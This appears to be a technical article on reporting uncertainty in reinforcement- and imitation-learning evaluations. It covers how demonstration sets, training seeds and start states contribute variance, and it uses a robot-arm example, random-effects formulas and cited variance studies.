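# Reporting Uncertainty in Reinforcement-Learning and Imitation-Learning Evaluations: Demonstration Sets, Training Runs and Start States

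## What does an error bar on a trained policy's score describe?

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on what the machine currently observes. Researchers judge a policy by running it many times and reporting its average score, often with an error bar, a range meant to show how uncertain that score is. Chance affects the score through the examples the expert happened to record, the course that training took, and the situations that came up in the test. An error bar covers only the sources of chance that the researcher sampled more than once.

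Take a robot arm that has to learn to place an object on a tray. (The same arm serves as the example throughout.) A person steers it through the task 50 times by remote control. Each recording is a demonstration, a sequence of observations paired with the action the person took at each moment, and the 50 together are the demonstration set. The simplest way to learn from them is behaviour cloning, which treats copying the expert as ordinary supervised learning. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets it out, one cuts the demonstrations into M single pairs of an observation o and an action a, then looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average disagreement

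$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(a_j, f(o_j,\theta)\big),$$

where f is the network's output and the loss ℓ grows as that output departs from what the expert did.

Training starts from random weights and uses the pairs in random order. A number called the training seed fixes these random choices, though not always completely. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that graphics processors can add further randomness. A training run starts with a demonstration set and a seed and ends with a network with fixed weights, called a finished policy.

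A low loss does not show how well a policy will perform on a robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports on SmolVLA, a small pretrained robot model, trained with four seeds on the same 200 demonstrations. The four policies' errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%, yet on the real robot the arm began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. Measuring performance therefore requires running the policy. Each test, called an episode, begins from a start state, here the position of the object, and ends in a score. The score may be success or failure, whose average is the success rate, or it may be the return, the sum of the rewards during the episode.

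Suppose the finished policy succeeds from 78 of 100 random positions. A standard 95% interval for a proportion then runs from about 69% to 85%, and it describes that single policy's success rate over random positions. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports a similar real experiment, in which a low-cost arm had to put a green ball in a basket. Four policies, trained in separate runs of a method called ACT on the same 50 demonstrations, were tested on the same ten ball placements. They succeeded in 18 of 40 episodes, with a 95% interval from 31% to 60%. This interval describes a different quantity because it pools four policies over ten fixed positions.

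### Four scores for one robot

The estimand of an experiment is the exact quantity its author wants to estimate, including what the average is taken over. Let A be the training method, D the demonstration set and U the training seed, so that π = A(D, U) is the finished policy. Let q(π, s) be the expected score of π from start state s. We use an expectation because a physical robot's score can vary even when the policy and start state are the same. When Cowling tested the same network twice on the same ten placements, the two rounds differed by 2 successes on average.

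| Score | As an expectation | What stays fixed | What the average runs over | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel score | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} q(\pi,s_j)$ | The finished policy and a list of m start states | Chance events within episodes | Someone checking one policy against a standard list |
| Policy score | $\mathbb{E}_{s}[q(\pi,s)]$ | The finished policy | New start states, chance within episodes | Someone deploying this one policy |
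| Retraining score | $\mathbb{E}_{U,s}[q(A(D,U),s)]$ | The method and these 50 demonstrations | Training seeds, start states, chance within episodes | Someone choosing a method for demonstrations already in hand |
| Method score | $\mathbb{E}_{D,U,s}[q(A(D,U),s)]$ | The method, the number of demonstrations and the way of collecting them | Demonstration sets, training seeds, start states, chance within episodes | Someone choosing a method who will record new demonstrations |

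*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) distinguishes between evaluating a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, and evaluating the algorithm that trains it. A company that makes an instrument for recognising blood cells ships one finished classifier and wants to know how accurate it is. A company that sells a junk-mail filter ships the learning algorithm itself, because the filter goes on learning from each customer's mail, so it wants to know how good the resulting classifiers tend to be. Similarly, someone installing the robot arm in a workshop needs to know how well one trained policy performs, while a laboratory choosing between two imitation-learning methods needs to know how good the policies from each method tend to be.

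Dietterich also listed four things a statistical test must account for: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. For the arm, the first three correspond to start states, demonstration sets and training seeds. Wrong labels also occur, as Cowling found by comparing the operator's score sheet with the recordings, which conflicted in 27 of 1,340 episodes.

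**Panel score and policy score.** In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran two shirt-folding policies five times each from each of the same five starting arrangements (the panel). The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of episodes. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. More repetitions would give a more precise estimate of the panel score. But the policy score depends on how often a robot in use will meet an arrangement as hard as that one, which repeating the same five arrangements doesn't measure. In a simulator without randomness, rerunning a deterministic policy on the panel reproduces every episode, so only the policy score needs an error bar.

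The policy score also applies to new start states only if they come from the same source as the old ones. After their laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran one of the shirt policies from four of the arrangements. It failed in all 8 episodes, having earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. An interval computed from the earlier episodes could not have accounted for such a change.

Confusing a policy's score with a method's score does the most damage, because the experiment that yields a policy score is easy to run and the claim people want to make is usually about the method. *Error bars*, a University of Edinburgh course note, explains that a standard error on a test set describes one fitted model and leaves open whether the method would work if someone ran training again. *DynamicManip* (2026), a study of robots that handle moving objects, shows how easily the two are confused.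 It gives 95% intervals from 100 simulated trials of the policy in each setting. On an object-catching task, the interval is 44% to 63% after 10 demonstrations and 28% to 47% after 50. This suggests that the particular policy trained on 50 demonstrations probably catches less often than the one trained on 10. It doesn't show that extra demonstrations hurt, because another training run might reverse the order, and trials of one policy per setting give no idea how likely that is.

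The opposite mistake also happens. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing and trains on the rest, and most users take the result as the error of the model they have in hand. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least-squares regression it instead estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. In the table's terms, this is a method score that users were mistaking for a policy score.

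**Retraining score and method score.** Cowling fixed the 50 demonstrations before training, so the four ACT seeds differed only in sampling order, noise and whichever initial weights were random. Averaging over them moves towards the retraining score, though on a fixed panel of placements. Real experiments often mix rows of the table in this way. To approach the method score, Cowling would have had to record several separate sets of 50. In other studies the seed also picks which demonstrations go into training, so a score "averaged over five seeds" is also averaged over the choice of demonstrations. Both designs are valid. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) note that a researcher can hold each factor constant or let it vary, depending on the goal of the analysis. A reader can't tell from the numbers which factors were held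 constant.

### Plus or minus what?

The symbol ± is ambiguous even when the estimand is clear. Suppose the laboratory records four more sets of 50 demonstrations, trains one policy on each with a new seed, and tests each policy on 100 new random positions. Including the original policy, the five success rates are 78%, 62%, 86%, 70% and 74%. The following are three common ways to report their mean of 74%.

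| Written as | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 74 ± 8.9 | Standard deviation | $\sqrt{(4^2+12^2+12^2+4^2+0^2)/4}$ |
| 74 ± 4.0 | Standard error | $8.9/\sqrt{5}$ |
| 74 ± 11.1 | 95% confidence interval | $2.776 \times 4.0$ |

The standard deviation is the typical distance of one run's score from the average. It includes some noise from the 100 test episodes. The standard error estimates the standard deviation of the means the laboratory would get if it repeated the whole five-run experiment many times. It is smaller than the standard deviation of the runs because high and low scores partly cancel when averaged. For n independent scores with variance σ², the mean has variance σ²/n.

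Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the standard deviation approaches its true value as runs accumulate, while a confidence interval keeps shrinking. With 500 runs of the arm, the standard deviation would still be near 9 points, but the standard error would be about 0.4.

A confidence interval is a range computed by a rule with a stated coverage, which is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. Agarwal and colleagues define the true score as the one that unlimited runs would give, so if one repeated the experiment with new runs each time, 95% of the 95% intervals should contain that score. For a handful of roughly bell-shaped scores, the usual rule multiplies the standard error by a number from Student's t distribution. That number is large when there are few runs, because the estimate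 of the spread is then uncertain. Patterson and colleagues give 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand, so the familiar rule of doubling the standard error makes the interval far too narrow for three runs.

A bar of one standard error is a confidence interval with a low confidence level. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the level as 68% in large samples and 58% when n is 3. For the five runs of the arm, it is 63%. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that viewers nonetheless read such bars as close to certain, and complains that AI laboratories often leave them unlabelled. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* reports that only a handful of the students shown bars of an unstated type noticed the omission.

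Which of the three is useful depends on the decision. A laboratory that will train many policies, or that wants to compare two methods on average, needs the confidence interval. The standard deviation is more useful to a workshop that will record 50 demonstrations, train once and use the resulting policy, because its run will be one draw from the spread. An average can badly mislead such a workshop when the spread is lopsided. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a task in which a car must climb out of a valley. Most agents scored near −450 and some near −250, so the mean return of about −425 described neither group.

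The arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on where the five scores came from. If the laboratory had trained all five policies on the original 50 demonstrations, the same scores would still give ± 11.1, but the interval would be for the retraining score. If it had tested the original policy in five batches of 100 fresh positions, the interval would be for the policy score. (Real scores from those designs would usually be closer together.) The label therefore has to name what varied as well as the type of bar. Both items are on the conference checklist that *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces.

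Some robotics papers already distinguish evaluation uncertainty from variability across training seeds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports final success rates of 85%, 82.5% and 92.5% for three training seeds on one task, with 40 trials each, and notes that an interval from one policy's trials would describe evaluation uncertainty, not variability across seeds. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports both in one table. On the longest tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, its policy scores 96.9 ± 0.3, where 0.3 is the standard deviation across three seeds, and a separate row gives 95% intervals over test episodes. Treating all 1,500 episodes as independent gives a half-width of about 0.9 points for that score, three times the 0.3, so a reader who mistook the ± 0.3 for a confidence interval would think the score much more precise than it is.

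### Learning without demonstrations

In reinforcement learning without demonstrations nobody hands the machine a data set. It gathers its own experience, and what it gathers depends on what it has learned so far. Patterson and colleagues separate the agent, a single learner in its environment, from the algorithm, the process that produces agents, and they compare the two to one laboratory rat and its subspecies. Agents from one algorithm differ for two reasons, their random initial weights and the stream of experience each happens to meet. The seeds of the agent and its environment govern both. There is no set D to hold fixed while U varies, so the retraining score and the method score merge into one:

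$$\mathbb{E}_{U,s}[q(A(U),s)].$$

We now redraw the training run instead of the demonstration set. The definitions of the panel score and the policy score stay the same.

Agarwal and colleagues' main experiment has the same layout as the robot arm experiment. They trained each of several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games, and scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. The 10,000 episodes for one algorithm on one game therefore give only 100 independent scores. Some studies instead add up the reward an agent earns while it is still learning. That score measures the whole training run rather than a finished policy, so the only quantity to estimate is the average over runs.

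Offline reinforcement learning falls between the two cases. It trains a policy on a fixed log of observations, actions and rewards recorded from an earlier controller or person, and collects no new data during training. Unlike a set of expert demonstrations, the log may contain a lot of poor behaviour, and the method uses the rewards to tell good from bad. For an error bar, the log takes the place of D. Training with ten seeds on one public log estimates the retraining score for that log. Estimating how the method would do with other logs of the same kind requires training on other logs, because a single log is one draw of D even if it holds a million recorded steps.

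## Why does an interval over start states miss the variation between demonstration sets?

All the test episodes of one trained policy depend on the same demonstration set. Suppose the person steering the robot arm happened to record few examples with the object near the left edge of the table. A policy trained on those recordings may fail there, and testing more start positions won't change that. It also won't show how a policy trained on another 50 recordings would perform, because the laboratory didn't test one.

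A random-effects model shows how much uncertainty the interval leaves out. It treats each source of chance as a random amount added to the score, and it records which episodes share the same amount. Let i number the demonstration sets, j the training seeds used with a set, and k the start states. The score of one episode is then

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + d_i + u_{ij} + s_k + r_{ijk}.$$

- μ is the method score, the average over everything.
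- d_i is the effect of demonstration set i: how far policies trained on it lie above or below μ on average.
- u_ij is the further effect of training with seed j on that set.
- s_k is the effect of start state k, which is positive if policies in general find it easy.
- r_ijk is the remainder. It contains chance within the episode and also the interaction between policy and start state, since one policy may cope with a position that defeats another.

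Each effect has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the others. The effects need not be normally distributed, so the model also works for success-or-failure scores. Their variances, σ²_D, σ²_U, σ²_S and σ²_R, are called the variance components.

The retraining score for set i is μ + d_i, and the policy score is μ + d_i + u_ij. Both d_i and u_ij are constant across a policy's episodes, so they shift an interval computed from those episodes without widening it.

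The model gives each seed a separate effect for each demonstration set, because the same seed may produce a good policy from one set and a poor one from another. Cowling reused seeds with different numbers of demonstrations to look for any that did well regardless of the data. For SmolVLA, no seed was consistently better, although the p-value of 0.07 makes this result uncertain.

### How the variances add up

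Suppose the laboratory records n separate demonstration sets, trains one policy on each, and tests every policy from m new start states of its own. The average of all nm scores contains n independent set effects and n independent seed effects, but nm start-state effects and nm remainders. Averaging N independent amounts divides their variance by N, and the variances of independent effects add, so

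$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_U^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_R^2}{nm}.$$

The number of episodes per policy, m, appears only in the last term. Unlimited testing would remove that term and leave the first unchanged.

To put numbers on this, imagine a method whose policies succeed 60% of the time on average. Let the set variance be 0.0064 and the seed variance 0.0036, which correspond to standard deviations of 8 and 6 percentage points. A success-or-failure score with a mean of 0.6 has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so start states and the remainder together account for the other 0.23. With five demonstration sets and 100 episodes per policy, the standard error is

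$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0064+0.0036}{5}+\frac{0.23}{500}} = \sqrt{0.00246} \approx 0.050,$$

or 5.0 points.

Treating the 500 pooled episodes as independent coin flips gives a standard error of √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points. This divides the whole variance of 0.24 by 500, including the 0.010 that comes from sets and seeds, which is averaged over only five policies. Sets and seeds are easy to overlook because they contribute just 4% of the variance of a single episode, but they contribute 81% of the variance of the average.

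The pooled 95% interval reaches 4.3 points either side of the observed average, while the average itself typically misses the true 60% by about 5 points. If the averages follow a bell curve, the interval contains the true value in about 61% of repeated experiments. More testing makes this worse:

| Episodes per policy (five policies) | Correct standard error | Pooled standard error | Coverage of the pooled 95% interval |
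|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 points | 6.9 points | 91% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 0.7 points | 24% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 episodes per policy requires 4,500 extra tests and makes the estimate half a point more precise. The pooled interval shrinks to a third of its width, although the average is almost as uncertain as before. Recording more demonstration sets improves the estimate but doesn't fix the pooled interval's coverage. With 50 sets and 100 episodes each, both standard errors would shrink by the same factor, so coverage would stay at 61%.

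These 500 episodes give about the same precision as 98 independent episodes, each from a newly trained policy (0.24/0.00246 ≈ 98). Running more episodes with the same five policies could not raise that number above 120.

The simplest correct analysis treats each policy's average as a single data point, as in the earlier analysis of the arm's five success rates. The variance of one average is 0.010 + 0.23/100 = 0.0123, so its standard deviation is about 11 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 5.0 points again. The spread of the averages already includes the effects of sets, seeds and episodes, so the laboratory can estimate the standard error without knowing the separate variance components. With the t multiplier for five averages, the interval typically extends about 13 points either side, three times as wide as the pooled one. These calculations assume that the laboratory recorded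 the sets independently. Sets cut from a common pool of recordings share material and need a different calculation.

### One panel for every policy

Benchmarks often test every policy from the same list of start states. The n policies then share m start-state effects, where separate testing would have supplied nm of them. Training more policies therefore no longer averages out the luck of the list, and the variance becomes

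$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_U^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}.$$

This formula applies when the claim is about new start states. If the claim is only about the listed states, their average difficulty is part of the quantity being estimated, so the term σ²_S/m drops out. σ²_R still includes the interaction between policies and start states, because another five policies would perform poorly from different states on the list.

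Suppose that 0.05 of the earlier 0.23 comes from start states and the other 0.18 comes from everything else. The standard errors for five policies tested on one panel of 100 positions are as follows.

| Claim | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The method's average on these 100 positions | 0.010/5 + 0.18/500 = 0.00236 | 4.9 points |
| The method's average on new positions | 0.010/5 + 0.05/100 + 0.18/500 = 0.00286 | 5.3 points |

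The pooled coin-flip interval now covers the true value for new positions about 58% of the time. Averaging each policy first no longer fully solves the problem. If the panel is easy, all five averages rise together, so the spread among them doesn't reflect it. The standard error computed from the five averages therefore estimates only the 4.9 points for the panel, and a claim about new positions requires adding the panel term separately.

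The difference is small with five policies but grows with the number of training runs. With fifty policies tested on the same panel, the standard error would be 1.5 points for the panel and 2.7 points for new positions. Even with unlimited policies, the standard error for new positions could not fall below √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points.

This limit applied to a reinforcement-learning experiment in *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), which trained small agents to pick up a red ball in a grid world and tested them on 64 fixed maps. There were no demonstrations, so the variance formula has one term for training seeds instead of separate terms for sets and seeds, and it includes the map term only for claims about new maps. For the agent without memory, the map term alone exceeded the variance that a 95% interval of ± 5 points allows. An interval that narrow for new maps would therefore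 have required testing on more maps, however many agents were trained.

Statisticians call an effect random when the conclusion should extend beyond the examples in the experiment, and fixed when it concerns only those examples. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, advises researchers to treat the models doing the rating as random if they want to draw conclusions about competent language models in general, and as fixed if they will only ever use a specific few.

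### What one run per set cannot separate

When each demonstration set has only one training run, d_i and u_ij always appear as a sum, so it is impossible to tell whether a policy scored low because of poor recordings or an unlucky seed. For example, the arm's five success rates (78%, 62%, 86%, 70% and 74%) have a variance of 0.0080, of which about 0.0019 is the chance variation expected from 100 episodes per policy. The other 0.0061 estimates σ²_D + σ²_U and could come entirely from the recordings, entirely from the seeds, or from any mixture of the two.

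An interval on the method score doesn't require the split, because the formula uses only the sum. The split matters to someone who is deciding whether to record more demonstrations or train again on the existing ones, or who wants the retraining score.

Separating the two requires at least two seeds on each of several sets. With J runs per set, again with new start states for every run, the variance of the average is

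$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_U^2}{nJ} + \frac{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_R^2}{nJm}.$$

To estimate the components, the laboratory first computes the variance of the run averages within each set, which reflects seeds and episode noise but not the recordings. It then computes the variance of the set averages, which includes 1/J of the within-set variance, and subtracts that part to estimate σ²_D. With few sets, the estimate is rough and can be negative, in which case researchers usually report zero, as Reveron-Fonseca did.

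In the 60% example, a second seed for each of the five sets would reduce the standard error from 5.0 to 4.3 points. More seeds could not reduce it below 3.6 points, because that much comes from having only five sets.

Training every run on the same demonstration set can make the interval far too narrow for the method score. With five seeds and 100 episodes per seed, the spread of the seed averages gives a standard error of 3.4 points, which is correct for the retraining score. As an estimate of the method score, the same overall average has a standard error of 8.7 points, because the set's effect is present in all five runs and doesn't average out. An interval computed from the seeds can't include that effect, just as an interval computed from the start states can't include the effect of the seed.

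Similar limits apply to the other components. The following table lists what each design can estimate.

| Design | Variances the data can estimate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One set, one run | Variation between that policy's episodes | Set and seed effects, both hidden in the average |
| One set, several seeds | Seed variance for that set | The set's effect, hidden in the average |
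| Several sets, one run each, new start states for each | Sets plus seeds; start states plus remainder | Set with seed; start state with interaction and chance |
| Several sets, one run each, one shared panel | Sets plus seeds; start states; remainder | Set with seed; interaction with chance |
| Several sets, several seeds each, shared panel run repeatedly | All of them | Nothing in this model |

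Separating interaction from chance requires running the same policy from the same start state more than once. Reveron-Fonseca reran every trained agent three times on each map with its weights fixed, and so could distinguish maps that were hard for particular agents from failures that would not recur. If the policy is deterministic and the simulator has no randomness, all the remaining variation is interaction.

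### Exams, words and classifiers

Psychologists worked out this arithmetic for exams in the 1960s. A pupil's essay mark depends on the question and the marker as well as the pupil's ability, but the older theory of test scores had a single error term. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to separate the sources of error. In *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965), they treated the case of two sources and proposed using the estimated variance components to design an efficient test.

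Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example in which markers grade pupils' answers to essay questions. The questions have a variance of 0.06, and a further 0.15 comes from pupils finding different questions hard. The corresponding variances for markers are 0.02 and 0.04, and the residual variance is 0.12. Each component is divided by the number of questions, markers or both that it involves, so with three questions and two markers the standard error of a pupil's mark is 0.35. Adding markers cannot reduce it below √(0.21/3), or 0.26, because the three questions alone contribute that much. The questions correspond to demonstration sets and the markers to episodes.

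Under the theory, the examiner must also name the "universe of generalization", the range of conditions to which the conclusion should apply. If that range contains only the three questions in the exam, the variation between questions no longer counts as error, and the standard error in Brennan's example drops from 0.35 to 0.22. The pupils' answers and marks are the same, but the claim is narrower, as it is when a laboratory restricts its conclusion to a fixed panel.

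Reveron-Fonseca notes that researchers have rarely applied generalizability theory to reinforcement-learning agents. Researchers have begun to use it in tests of language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies everything expected to vary in use, so that the researcher can see where most of the variance comes from before fixing the design.

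In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark found the same mistake throughout the study of language and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster. The usual analysis averaged each person's times for the nouns and for the verbs, then tested whether the difference held across people. But if the chosen nouns happen to be easy, everyone will read them faster. Adding people makes the difference look more certain, even though the words are still the same. The test supports a conclusion about new readers of these words, but researchers were drawing conclusions about nouns and verbs in general.

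Clark's remedy combined two tests. One, F₁, treats people as the random sample, and the other, F₂, treats words as the random sample. The combined statistic, min F′, follows from

$$\frac{1}{\min F'} = \frac{1}{F_1}+\frac{1}{F_2}.$$

Each F divides the squared effect by an error variance, so adding the inverses adds the two error variances, much as the formula for the arm adds a term for sets to a term for episodes. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments with no real difference. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. The pooled interval for the arm fails on a similar scale, missing the true value in 39% of experiments instead of the intended 5%. When the words differed little, however, min F′ was very conservative, and tests using it would have missed real effects.

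Clark's argument also assumes that researchers draw their words at random, and critics said they often don't. Schuurman (2011) summarises a 1999 reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters match the words in the two conditions for difficulty or show the same words in both, which removes much of the bias. The equivalent for robots is to train two methods on the same demonstration sets. This helps when comparing the methods but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in either method's own score.

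Researchers kept making this mistake after Clark criticized it, including in other fields. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that few researchers would trust a brain-imaging study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely rely on equally small sets of pictures or sounds.

Research on classifiers comes closest to the robot's case, because the neglected sample there is also the training data. For years specialists believed they could safely neglect it. Fukunaga and Hayes calculated in 1989 how the uncertainty of a classifier's error rate depends on the number of training and test cases. Near the best possible classifier, the training contribution shrinks with the square of the number of training cases and soon becomes negligible, because the error rate is at its minimum there and small changes in the fitted classifier hardly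 affect it. Wagner, Chan and colleagues (1997), in *Finite-sample effects and resampling plans*, accordingly reported that the test sample accounts for most of the variance, which is then roughly that of coin flips.

Wagner later helped to show how limited this result was. In *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures*, Maloof, Beiden and Wagner (2002) used artificial data to train pairs of learning algorithms on ten training sets and test the resulting classifiers on one shared test set, repeating this 300 times for each setting. With 100 training cases per class, test cases contributed a variance of 0.0029 to a single classifier's accuracy measure, and training sets contributed 0.0017. Test cases therefore contributed more, as the older view held, but the test set was only a quarter the size of the training set, which favours that outcome.

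When Beiden, Maloof and Wagner (2003) compared two algorithms in *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing*, the order reversed, and the training set contributed more variation than the test set. Test cases that are hard for both algorithms don't affect the difference between them, and neither do training sets that are poor for both. Most of the remaining variation arose because some training sets suited one algorithm and others suited its rival. This pattern was weaker on a harder problem. They concluded that the rule that the test sample dominates "has only narrow applicability". We can't assume that a policy cloned from 50 recordings is near the best possible policy, so the rule doesn't justify ignoring its demonstration set.

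Yousef, Wagner and Loew (2006), in *Assessing Classifiers from Two Independent Data Sets Using ROC Analysis*, then showed how to estimate separately a classifier's accuracy given its own training set and the mean and variance of that accuracy over training sets. Chen and Gallas (2010), in *Training variability in the evaluation of automated classifiers*, compared trained classifiers to radiologists reading the same scans and distinguished three kinds of claim. In the 60% example, a claim about one policy after 100 episodes has a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the laboratory uses that policy's score to estimate the whole method's, the standard error is 11.1 points. For the average of five policies trained on separate sets, the standard error is the 5.0 points calculated above.

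If a workshop installs one policy and never retrains it, only the test cases can vary. Developers sometimes say the same of their own work because their training is finished and "frozen". Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, replies that developers of medical classifiers keep collecting data and updating their algorithms, after which performance can move well outside an interval based on test cases alone. The same applies to a published imitation-learning method, which other laboratories will train on their own recordings.

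Yousef gives the example of a dispute over cancer prognosis. Dave and colleagues trained a model to predict survival on biopsies from 95 lymphoma patients and tested it on 96 others. Its predictions were strongly associated with survival (p < 0.001). Tibshirani swapped the two groups, training on the 96 and holding back the 95, and the same procedure no longer produced the model. One swap is too little to estimate the variance between training sets. But adding patients to the original test could not have revealed the problem, because all the predictions would still have come from a model trained on the same 95.

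## How much variation have experiments found at each level?

In October 2026 two studies measured several of these variance components, one in a small simulated world and the other on a real robot arm. Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 reinforcement-learning agents on the red-ball task mentioned earlier, in which an agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch of a 7-by-7 grid and has 32 steps to pick up the ball. Half of the agents had an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, and the other half reacted only to the current view. Both halves used the same 30 training seeds. Every agent played the same 64 test maps once, and then three more times with its weights fixed. The agents sample their actions from learned probabilities, so the same agent can succeed on a map in one attempt and fail in the next. On average, the agents with memory succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and those without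 in 58.9%.

Cowling's study of the ball-and-basket task covers 1,340 real episodes over 17 days. Cowling arranged the demonstrations into subsets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing the smaller ones, and trained four kinds of policy on them. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task almost from scratch, while SmolVLA and the much larger π0.5 had already learned from other robots' recordings. Each test was a block of ten episodes, one from each of ten fixed ball placements. At each subset size, training runs with different seeds used the same demonstrations.

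### Running the same policy again

Reveron-Fonseca estimated the components below for the agents without memory. The last column gives each component's share of the variance between agents' scores when every agent plays the 64 maps once.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of the variance between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 5.7 points | 58% |
| Map | 0.0911 | 30 points | None, because all agents play the same maps |
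| Interaction of seed and map | 0.0184 | 14 points | 5% |
| Chance within an episode | 0.1313 | 36 points | 37% |

The four variances add up to 0.244, close to 0.242, the variance of any success-or-failure score with this average. The seed contributes only about 1% of the total, but averaging over 64 maps doesn't shrink the seed component as it does the interaction and chance components.

Chance within episodes accounted for 16% of the variance between scores for agents with memory, and 25% of the variance in the gap between agents with and without memory, paired by seed. Most of the variation in final success therefore came from real differences between agents, which repeating the test would not remove. When Reveron-Fonseca compared two rounds of re-evaluation, the scores correlated at 0.81 for agents with memory and 0.70 for those without.

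A yes-or-no summary of the same training runs was much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca tested each agent on 32 other maps every 10,000 training steps and counted the task as "acquired" once two tests in a row reached 75%. By this rule, 26 of the 30 agents with memory acquired the task, and none of the others did. Replaying the saved agents with new random draws changed the result for 8 of the 30. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in the yes-or-no result, and the 95% interval for the seed component included zero.

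The cutoff causes this, because an agent with a true success rate of 77% can easily pass one test and fail the next. The chance variance for agents with memory was 0.0778, so a test on 32 maps has a standard deviation of about √(0.0778/32), or 5 percentage points.

A score can also be noisy because there is little real variation between agents. Reveron-Fonseca computed the area under each agent's learning curve, which depends on how early an agent learns as well as how well it learns. For the agents without memory, this measure was 75% noise, even though it averages over many tests, because those agents all learned at nearly the same pace.

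On the real arm, chance within episodes played a larger part. In each of 12 pairs of blocks, Cowling tested the same finished policy twice on the same ten placements. The two totals differed by 2 successes on average, and 40 of the 120 placements changed outcome. If every episode had been an independent draw at the pair's average success rate, 44 changes would have been expected.

These two numbers give a rough estimate of how much the placement matters. Suppose a policy succeeds from a placement with probability q. Two attempts then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and the average of this over placements is

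$$2\bar q(1-\bar q) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q),$$

where q̄ is the policy's average success rate. The first term corresponds to the 44 expected changes, and the shortfall to 40 comes from the second. For a given policy, the placement therefore explains about 1 − 40/44, or 9%, of the variance of one episode, and chance explains the other 91%. With so few pairs, the true share for placements could be zero or as high as a third. In the grid world, chance explained only 55% of the corresponding variance for agents without memory.

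Some of the seemingly random variation in robot results may come from conditions that change between sessions. Repeat tests of Diffusion Policy varied 2.2 times as much as independent draws would, although this is uncertain (p = 0.07). One of its policies scored 7 out of 10 and then 2 out of 10 six days later. If the light or the wear on the balls contributed to that drop, running more episodes on a single day would not average out their effect.

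Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, ran a much larger repeat test in simulation. They ran each of 50 finished policies three times through the same 1,150 episodes in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 23 tasks. They reused every random seed, but the results still varied because the software doesn't reproduce each calculation exactly. The standard deviation of a policy's three success rates ranged from 0.05 to 2.1 percentage points, with a root mean square of 0.9. If every episode were an independent coin flip with the policy's overall success rate, that figure would be 1.4. Chance therefore made up a little under half of the variance of one episode (0.9²/1.4²), and differences between tasks and start states made up the rest. Yang and colleagues warn that these standard deviations don't describe the uncertainty over newly sampled environments.

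### Different start states

Maps were the largest source of variation in the grid world after chance within episodes, but they add uncertainty only to claims about new maps. For the agents without memory, the added variance of 0.0911/64 by itself gives a 95% interval of ±7.4 points.

Testing every agent on the same list of maps doesn't make a comparison fully reliable either, since memory may help more on some maps than on others. In a second experiment with 20 new seeds, Reveron-Fonseca erased the memory of half the LSTM agents at every step, in both training and testing. The loss was 32 percentage points on the old test maps and 28 on 64 maps that no agent had seen. The figures come from different stages of training, so the new maps may not explain the whole difference.

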